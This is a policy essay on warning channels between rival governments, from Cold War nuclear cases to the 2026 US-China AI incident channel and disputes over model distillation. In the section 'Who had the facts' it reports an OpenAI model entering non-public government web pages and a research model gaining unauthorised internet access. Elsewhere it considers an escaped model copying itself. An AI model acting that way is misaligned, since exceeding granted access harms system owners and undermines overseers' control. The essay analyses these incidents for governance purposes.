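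The uranium plant at Valindaba mattered more than the test site that the warning had concerned. The CIA concluded that the plant would be able to produce enough material for several bombs a year. In September 1977, Brzezinski told the State Department that Carter wanted South Africa to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admit inspectors to the plant (*South Africa*, 1977). In return, the United States would supply fuel for two French-built power reactors. Washington could threaten to stop all nuclear trade with South Africa, but actually stopping it would have left Washington with little to bargain with. South Africa did not join the treaty until 1991.

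Eight months after the warning, the Americans were also "still far from certain" about what South Africa was doing, according to the interagency memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*. South Africa had learned that satellites could see the site. Its engineers had not tried to hide it in 1977, but in the 1980s they put a building over one of the shafts to conceal future preparations. Acting on a warning can teach the third party to hide better, which may make the next warning harder to give or to check.

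### Asking a rival about a strike on China

The superpowers had also approached each other about China's nuclear weapons. Both already knew about the Chinese programme, so the recipient learned little from these approaches. The government making the approach wanted to know whether its rival would help stop China, or at least stand aside during an attack.

In July 1963 Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy instructed him to find out Khrushchev's views on limiting or preventing China's nuclear development, and whether Khrushchev would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, when a Chinese test looked close, President Johnson's advisers agreed to explore joint preventive action with the Soviets. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised China's bomb with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin,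 who treated it as a given. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

By then the Soviet Union had quarrelled bitterly with China, and it had stopped helping with the Chinese bomb years earlier. But joining the leading capitalist power in attacking a communist state would have confirmed Chinese accusations that Khrushchev had betrayed the revolution. He may also have been less afraid of a Chinese bomb than Kennedy was.

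Five years later the two sides had changed places. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969 and again in August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat whom historians have identified as a KGB officer, had lunch in Washington with William Stearman of the State Department. Davydov asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations.

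Washington did not give Moscow the encouragement it may have wanted. President Nixon had already told his advisers that letting China be crushed would be against American interests. Later in August, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters in a background briefing that Moscow had been asking other communist governments how they would react to a strike. On 5 September, Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said in a speech that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. The Soviet Union did not attack. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October.

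Nobody has shown that Moscow had decided to attack, or therefore that the American response prevented an attack. Davydov may have been testing opinion for his superiors. The Soviets may also have hoped that news of their enquiries would reach Beijing and frighten the Chinese into talks, in which case Helms helped them.

These approaches carried a risk that the Kalahari message did not, because a government that asks how its rival would react to an attack may take silence as consent. In the Kalahari case, Brezhnev asked Carter to use diplomacy, which Carter could do without committing himself to anything else. An American official who received a question like the later ones, about striking a third country's AI data centre, would need a prompt answer from the president, because even a polite promise to look into it could mislead the other side.

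### Letting inspectors carry the evidence

A government that wants to expose a weapons programme can also go to international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies partly on intelligence from governments to find undeclared sites. Governments hesitate to share it because, as the South African case illustrates, evidence detailed enough to convince others may also reveal to the violator how it was caught.

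Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this problem in a 2019 article, *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They collected new data on the intelligence that governments had disclosed to the IAEA, and examined all known cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons. The agency became better at protecting secrets after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors. Carnegie and Carson found that governments then shared more intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

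In February 1993 the IAEA showed its governing board American satellite photographs of two sites that North Korea appeared to have hidden at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The agency's own analysis of nuclear samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so the board did not have to rely on Washington's word alone. North Korea still refused to admit inspectors to the sites and announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

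The statistical result fits the theory, but other changes came at the same time. The Cold War had just ended, several countries had given up nuclear programmes for their own reasons, and the shock over Iraq might have led governments to share more regardless of what the IAEA did about secrecy. The data also omit disclosures that remain secret. Carnegie and Carson also point out a political problem, since a government with good intelligence can choose which violators to report and other states cannot see the evidence for themselves.

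An inspectorate could also make a warning between rivals more credible. Beijing might dismiss an American report about a laboratory in another country but take it more seriously after neutral experts had examined it. AI has no such inspectorate, so for now an American warning would have to persuade Beijing on its own merits.

### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies sometimes have to warn a rival even if the two governments have no agreement. Intelligence Community Directive 191, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2015, applies when an agency acquires credible and specific information that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person or group. The agency must warn the intended victims or those responsible for protecting them, even if the victims are not American.

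The directive includes several exceptions. For example, an agency need not warn people who already know of the threat or who are terrorists themselves, and it can stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its staff, sources or methods. When it does warn, it can conceal where the information came from, which protects sources but gives a suspicious recipient less to check.

On 3 January 2024 two bombs killed more than 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, where a crowd had gathered to mark the anniversary of General Qassem Soleimani's death. The Islamic State claimed the attack. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly warned Iran beforehand. American officials said the warning was early enough, and specific enough about the location, to have been useful. Both countries were enemies of the Islamic State, but an American drone had killed Soleimani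 in 2020, so Iranian officials had an obvious reason to distrust American advice about the safety of his mourners. Or they may have believed the warning and failed to find the bombers.

The Moscow case two months later left a fuller public record. On 7 March the American embassy told Americans to avoid large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, for the next 48 hours because extremists were planning an imminent attack. Washington also warned the Russian government privately. On 19 March Putin dismissed such public warnings as blackmail intended to frighten Russians and destabilise the country. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow. A branch of the Islamic State claimed responsibility.

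The two governments disagree about what the private warning contained. The Washington Post reported that American officials had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. Naryshkin, Russia's foreign intelligence chief, said the information was too general to identify the attackers. Both accounts could be true, since American officials could have named the building without identifying the gunmen. The FSB had announced on 7 March that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. When the 48 hours passed without an attack, Russian officials may have thought the danger was over.

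A country that receives a warning may suspect its rival of inventing the threat to cause panic, divert police or see how the country responds. By 2024 Russia had more reason for suspicion because the United States was arming Ukraine. Washington had also made its warning public, which allowed Putin to treat it as propaganda, though the embassy could hardly have warned thousands of Americans in Moscow in secret.

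Russia had believed the CIA before. In December 2017 Putin telephoned Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped the FSB arrest members of an Islamic State cell who were planning to bomb Kazan Cathedral in St Petersburg. Relations were already poor, though far better than they became after the invasion of Ukraine. The FSB also had suspects to investigate, which Naryshkin said it lacked before the Crocus attack.

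### When a warning leads to action

Shared fear of the third party explains much of the difference between the Kalahari message and the approaches over China. It does not explain why the warnings about Kerman and Moscow failed, since Iran and Russia had good reason to fear the Islamic State. Carter could check the Kalahari site by satellite before deciding whether to believe Brezhnev. But a security service told that gunmen may attack a concert has to start guarding concert halls before it can check the warning, and if no attack follows, it cannot tell whether the warning was false or the guards deterred the gunmen.

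The recipient must also have some leverage over the third party. The United States could threaten to cut off South Africa's nuclear supplies, and in 2017 the FSB could arrest people on Russian soil. Neither Washington nor Moscow had comparable leverage over China's nuclear weapons program, so the only serious option they could discuss was force.

A warning to Beijing about an AI system in criminal hands would therefore be most useful if it included the addresses of the computers involved and those computers were in China. Chinese police could then inspect them without having to trust Washington. Sharing the addresses might reveal that American intelligence had broken into a Chinese network, and if the criminals had stolen an advanced American model, it would also show the Chinese government where to find a copy. Washington would have to decide for itself whether to take those risks, because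 the duty-to-warn directive requires a warning only when there is a specific threat to people's lives or safety, and a stolen model does not by itself create one.

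## The record so far: AI incidents and US-China contacts

The US-China incident channel, agreed in September 2026, could in principle carry a warning about an AI system controlled by criminals. It followed more than two years of irregular official contact on AI, mostly between presidents, diplomats and trade negotiators.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 the United States and China decided to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

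The two delegations seem to have come for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated the meeting as specialised talks on technology and national security, while China saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as with earlier climate talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society considers the Americans generalists too, and gives this as the main reason the channel disappeared when Trump replaced Biden. Both descriptions of the Americans may be fair, since their leaders specialised in technology policy but worked in offices that did not test AI models.

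At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Both sides probably gave up little by making the statement, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch missiles. But neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check that humans remain in control.

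Official talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would open a dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society. But Bessent said talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors would probably begin within four to eight weeks. The first formal AI session took place about four months after the visit, during trade talks in New York. Bessent proposed an incident alert system there on 20 September. The two sides kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, and Beijing did not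 immediately say whether it would accept the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Beijing accepted within a week, and the two governments published their texts a day apart. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, still uses "AI". This difference in terms is harmless, but the two governments could just as easily understand "incident" differently.

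In China's fuller account of the conversation, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Wang Yi, the foreign minister, added that they should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Wang was probably complaining about American technology controls. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That agreement leaves open where a government should report an accident involving a military AI system.

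On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says*, 2026). He expected the talks to cover pre-release testing of advanced models and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

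Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not go into what superintelligence means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

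If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding goes much further than the Lima statement, because it covers every military use of AI. It is also much vaguer. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike, by choosing the area where a drone may attack, or by reading a report afterwards. American and Chinese officers asked separately to describe the limit might give different answers, so the understanding poorly meets the condition that a limit be obvious to both sides.

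It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange promised for November. The South Korean news agency Yonhap had read the September text that way, in a report carried by The Korea Times. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who runs the contacts

The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had put Bessent in charge of. Four sources told Reuters that he would also lead the American side on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally been important in AI policy, and that Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate the many agencies that want a role. In China, Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees trade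 negotiations with the United States. China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent and He have better access to their leaders than most technical officials do. But if one government walks out of the trade talks over tariffs, the AI dialogue could stop too. China might also ask for trade concessions in return for staying in the incident channel. Karson and Koh raise this worry but argue that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it about equally. The contacts have survived one test so far. The United States tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and Xi still met Trump.

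The contacts also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Bessent said that relations between the countries were now defined by the relationship between their presidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Wang called the contact between Trump and Xi the most valuable strategic asset in the countries' relationship. By late September, the two presidents had met three times and spoken by phone five times. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands.

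According to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced an AI task force in October called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA. His appointment to the task force gives the agencies more influence over what Washington wants from the talks, but it does not make him the negotiator.

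Published accounts of the talks name no participants from the CIA or China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). According to Asia Society, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs lists the supporting Chinese agencies, which include the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Asia Society also doubts that the NSA should join the first rounds, because it is primarily an intelligence organisation.

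The delegate lists are weak evidence that the intelligence services were not involved, because a government can leave an intelligence officer off a list. Asia Society notes that parts of China's security apparatus may stay out of sight while the foreign ministry handles the talks. The CIA and the MSS may also have discussed AI in secret. But supporters of an intelligence-run channel cannot count the agreements of 2024 to 2026 as evidence that such a channel works, since the people known to have negotiated them worked outside the intelligence services.

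### Who had the facts

Two incidents at the American company OpenAI give an idea of what a quiet channel would have to work with.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. Because OpenAI ran the exercise, it was best placed to know what the model had been told to do and why it had entered the site. Australian officials might have found signs of an intruder in their own records, but those signs would not necessarily have shown that the intruder was an AI model in a test.

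Australia is an American ally. Suppose the website had belonged to China's health ministry instead. Chinese security officials would have seen someone using American computers to enter a government system, and might reasonably have suspected the NSA. If Beijing had then asked the CIA, a truthful officer could have said only that the CIA knew nothing about it, and a guilty officer would have said the same. To give a more convincing answer, the CIA or an American civilian agency would have needed OpenAI's records of the exercise and permission to show some of them to China. The quality of the link between OpenAI and Washington would therefore have mattered more than which agency contacted Beijing.

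That link is weak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing advanced models, relies on voluntary arrangements with the companies. According to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, but this is also voluntary. It might not cover a model still in training, which seems to have caused the trouble in Australia. Karson and Koh describe China's arrangements for reporting AI incidents as underdeveloped as well.

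In the other incident, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause began on the day Bessent proposed the alert system in New York and was still in force when the two governments announced the incident channel.

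OpenAI could stop its own work without help from either government. Even if the channel had existed, OpenAI probably would not have had to use it, because Karson and Koh count something as an AI incident only if it endangers life or property, and limited internet access does not do that by itself. But a warning sent only after such a model had copied itself elsewhere might come too late to be much use. OpenAI says it can now stop a model in training from producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Neither government has said how long it should take to answer an alert.

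A lower threshold would produce more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that developers in one country have 50 such scares a year and one becomes an emergency. A channel that carried all 50 would send about one message a week, and 49 of the 50 would be false alarms. The recipient might stop paying attention, but weekly messages would also keep the staff in practice, as missile notices do for the American and Russian risk reduction centres. Low-level notices could perhaps go out in a fixed form that required no response, with emergencies marked separately.

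Sending so many notices would reveal which safeguards had failed at which companies. A Chinese reader could learn something about the weak points of American laboratories, and American companies would have a reason to report as little as possible.

In both cases, the publicly known facts came mainly from companies rather than intelligence services. Intelligence services matter more when the developer does not know what has happened or has a reason to hide it. For example, intelligence analysts helped uncover the Russian network that planted disinformation for chatbots to absorb, which the companies training those chatbots had apparently not noticed.

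### A civilian channel for technical facts

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed the main design for an incident channel. They published it before the September summit and described it as provisional. It specifies several details that the governments have left open.

| Question | What the governments had said publicly by 17 November | What Karson and Koh propose |
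|---|---|---|
| What calls for a message? | A "serious incident", which neither has defined | An event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who runs the channel? | Nothing | Civilian agencies, such as the State Department with CAISI, and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator |
| How fast should it work? | Bessent wants swift notification | Faster than diplomatic cables or existing hotlines |
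| What must the recipient do? | Nothing | Nothing enforceable, because the channel is voluntary |

Staff would use the channel routinely between emergencies. Three tiers would set out when to use it and how it should work in each case. Karson and Koh base the tiers partly on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands.

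Each message would follow a standard template, which the two sides could draft using existing lists of AI harms. The staff who answer at night may never have met their counterparts, and a form with set questions, such as whether the system is still running and how the sender knows, leaves less room for mistranslation than a conversation does.

The State Department handles the US side of the missile notices. Karson and Koh suggest copying that arrangement, in which a diplomat is the director and a senior military officer the deputy. In an AI version, the deputy would come from CAISI, which already deals with the leading developers.

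CAISI may not be a steady partner. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its model evaluations. Asia Society uses CAISI as an example of what it calls the expertise-authority gap, in which the officials who understand advanced models are not the ones with power. A channel could therefore deliver an accurate message to an office that cannot get anyone to act on it.

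The same gap affects the choice of a Chinese host. Asia Society considers the foreign ministry too junior and too short of technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), looks stronger because it already requires security assessments of large AI models and answers to a Communist Party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Karson and Koh mention the CAC as a possible lead host, and it seems the better choice if speed matters most. But the CAC also controls what people in China may read online, and its head is a deputy chief of the party's propaganda department. Because its job includes suppressing embarrassing news, it may hesitate to share such news with Washington.

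Karson and Koh advise starting on the channel now, while they think political conditions are favourable, instead of waiting until each country has a good system for collecting reports from its own companies. Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos model only to a limited group appears to have made the Trump administration take advanced AI more seriously, and it also worried Chinese experts. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of technology slipping out of control.

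### The case for using the intelligence services

Karson and Koh exclude questions of blame from their channel. The best argument for an intelligence-run channel is that it could handle those questions. In RAND's crisis games, every group's response depended on who was behind the attack. A Chinese official who finds an American AI system inside a power network will first want to know whether somebody sent it. A civilian officer reading from a template could describe the system but could not discuss that question. Intelligence officers discuss such questions as part of their job, and the CIA used its contact with the KGB in this way after the murder of Richard Welch.

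A government may also find it easier to admit a mistake privately to one senior officer than in a notice that several agencies will read. India's long silence after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan suggests that embarrassment can be a bigger obstacle to disclosure than the lack of a telephone line.

Intelligence services may soon know more about dangerous models than civilian agencies do. Under the June 2026 executive order, national security agencies lead a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If the most relevant facts about an escaped model are classified, CAISI staff may be unable to share them, whereas an intelligence service is practiced at deciding which secrets it can safely reveal. The MSS also has strong cyber expertise, and its officers may have better access to powerful people in Beijing than diplomats do.

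Despite these advantages, intelligence services would have a conflict of interest. A service that receives a warning about an American model also learns that the model exists, what it can do and how its safeguards failed. The MSS might use that knowledge to steal the model or copy its methods of attack, and the CIA would have similar uses for a Chinese warning. Companies that expected their records to reach a foreign spy service would probably tell their own government less. In 1973, Vice Admiral Weinel instructed his delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets, which intelligence officers would find hard to do.

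The CIA and the KGB also had years of practice before they discussed anything as serious as the spread of weapons. Burns's 2023 visit to Beijing shows that the CIA can get meetings there, but restoring contact is much easier than warning the other side about an AI system that is spreading by the hour.

The two proposals can be combined. Karson and Koh want other mechanisms to deal with clearly hostile acts by states, and a line between the services could be one of them. But nobody may know in the first hour whether an incident is hostile. Governments could send the technical facts over the civilian line at once, whatever the cause, while the services or the leaders' offices argue about responsibility separately. They would have to keep the two lines consistent, unlike in 1962, when Feklisov and Khrushchev seemed to contradict each other.

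A civilian line seems like the better place to start for accidents like those at OpenAI, because the sender mainly needs to pass on facts from a company. An intelligence line is more useful when one government suspects the other.

### Doubts in both countries

Few of the American analysts quoted on the September talks expected much from them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that the two sides were unlikely to solve any major problem but might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models). Two months later in Shenzhen, the presidents had still not discussed in detail how to define superintelligence. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America also expected limited results, but thought a channel for sharing observations about AI incidents would be an important starting point, according to ThePrint.

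Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts the comparison with Cold War crisis contacts. He doubts that a channel will work well until the two governments agree on criteria for notifying each other and have a shared idea of how to respond. Without those, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could delay even that. EconoTimes reports both views.

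Chinese experts also worry that AI incidents could be misread. A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that countries that already distrust each other could easily mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for deliberate escalation. It recommends keeping channels on AI safety open even while the United States and China compete. Some Tsinghua scholars think a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and prefer narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises.

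Chinese doubts about Washington differ from American doubts about Beijing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. If American companies can choose what to tell their government, Beijing cannot take Washington's silence to mean that nothing has gone wrong. According to Asia Society, Beijing sees the leading American developers as part of the American security state because they cooperate closely with Washington. Chinese officials might therefore treat a company's account of an accident as a cover story supplied by the NSA.

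Letting the other side examine the model, the obvious remedy, would create a new dispute. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess an AI system's safety without access to it, and Americans can easily take this as an attempt to obtain their technology. An incident channel would avoid the problem only if it could carry evidence that was useful without the model, such as a list of the computers an escaped system had contacted. China could compare the list with its own network records.

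Asia Society suggests beginning with the danger that AI could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, since neither government wants that knowledge to spread. Cyberattacks are a harder subject, because Americans have recently learned of Chinese operations against their infrastructure. But in both OpenAI cases, a model gained access to a network it should not have reached, so the first real use of the channel may well concern network intrusions, which the two governments trust each other least to discuss.

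## Model theft, spying and sabotage: when the services are the source of the problem

US and Chinese intelligence services carry out some of the network intrusions that their governments find hardest to discuss. The officers who might warn a rival about a runaway AI system may also have orders to steal the rival's best model, or to prepare to disable the computers that run it.

How much quiet contact between the services can help depends on who took the model and how. Both governments want to stop criminals from stealing models, but they don't share that interest when the thief works for one of them. They may not even agree that distillation is wrong.

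### Keeping powerful models from criminals

Suppose a criminal gang copied an advanced American model and used it to attack banks in several countries. Washington could warn Beijing, much as Moscow warned Washington about South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari, because the gang would threaten both countries. But the United States had no use for a South African bomb, whereas China might want the stolen model. Beijing could help catch the gang and lose nothing if Chinese companies already had models as good, but if the stolen model was a year ahead of theirs, the MSS might prefer getting a copy to helping with an arrest.

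The gang might also sell to a government. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors said that i-Soon sometimes broke into email accounts on the orders of the MSS or the police, and sometimes on its own initiative before trying to sell them what it found. It charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each inbox. A thief with no government connection at the time of the theft could therefore gain one soon afterwards by selling what it stole.

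Bessent announced a protocol on non-state actors during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that it would set out best practices for keeping such groups from exploiting the strongest models. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious weaknesses in the software of banks and other companies, and officials feared what criminals or terrorists could do with it. The aim, as quoted by Brookings, was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". That could mean guarding weights against thieves, screening paying customers, or both.

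Bessent presented the protocol as a bargain between unequal parties. He doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, and said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and take them to the world. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a much looser commitment than a protocol. Semafor reported that American politicians did not divide neatly by party. Even supporters were wary of trusting China, and some sceptics thought talks could backfire. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

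Few details have followed. Bessent described the AI dialogue in his 10 November speech but did not mention the protocol, according to Newsroom America's summary. He may have dropped it, or the two sides may be pursuing parts of it under other names. The channel that Karson and Koh propose, for example, would carry alerts about stolen weights, but those alerts would come after a theft, which the protocol was supposed to prevent. Neither government appears to have published a standard for how well developers should protect their models.

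Any such standard would also have to deal with open models, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models for anyone to download. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Asia Times (2026), boasted that these models had become powerful enough to alarm America's leading laboratories. A protocol limited to theft would leave them available to criminals, but restricting publication would affect China much more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly keep their weights private. Asia Times also quotes a Chinese columnist, Chen Xia, who already suspected Washington of using the talks to lock other countries into rules that suited itself.

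### The quarrel over distillation

The best-documented accusations of 2025 and 2026 concern distillation, the training of one AI model on another's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Before the May summit, the White House science office issued a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China. According to a text from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memorandum called for government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence.

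In July Michael Kratsios, the head of that office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the charge and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers outside both governments complained that the accusation came without evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 model (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). Within days Beijing accused American companies of using Chinese examples to train their own models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

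American intelligence then joined the dispute publicly. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US agency for civilian cybersecurity) named six Chinese companies in a joint warning to American developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but alleged that these companies had used it to extract restricted capabilities since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

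EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists more detailed figures that Anthropic published the same month. They cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic linked to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
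| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The shorter periods may have caught unusually busy weeks. More importantly, Anthropic could count the questions it received but could not see what the companies did with the answers. Some of the traffic may have come from engineers who wanted help with their code. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its records. The figures are good evidence of very heavy use but weaker evidence of how much Claude contributed to any Chinese model. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

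A quiet channel could do little to resolve a complaint like this. Washington would have to persuade Beijing that using a product in breach of the seller's terms is a matter for governments, and then that a particular model came from such use. "Awareness" does not help much either, since a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it. American developers can also do a good deal to protect themselves. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, while blocking legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases.

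The quarrel has not stopped the two governments from talking. Bessent proposed the alert system 12 days after the advisory, and experts interviewed by Lim and Kok (2026) for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* saw room for cooperation on weaknesses that both countries share. On 30 September, less than a week after the summit that produced the incident channel, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), but talks on the channel went ahead.

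### What is known about stolen weights

Evidence about stolen weights is much thinner. The best-known loss was a leak in early 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online within days of Meta sharing them with approved researchers. In the same year an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company built its models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had not told the FBI because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they had been wrong, Washington would have had no opportunity to raise the intrusion with the government responsible.

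In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for the benefit of China. Ding had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The files would help someone build a data centre for training models, but they did not include model weights.

A more recent case is harder to interpret. In the summer of 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Cutting off access would stop someone from misusing or distilling the models through Anthropic's service, but it would not affect a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The demand is therefore slight evidence that the government was not worried about stolen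 weights.

If a state stole a model, the theft would probably not appear in public reports. The owner might not notice, and a company that did would have commercial reasons to stay silent. The state would be very unlikely to announce it. A sudden improvement in a rival's models would not prove theft, since distillation or good research could also explain it.

### The promise of 2015

The closest precedent for a promise not to steal models is the understanding on commercial cyber theft that Obama and Xi announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The understanding was informal, since neither side treated it as legally binding, but it was not tacit, since both governments published it.

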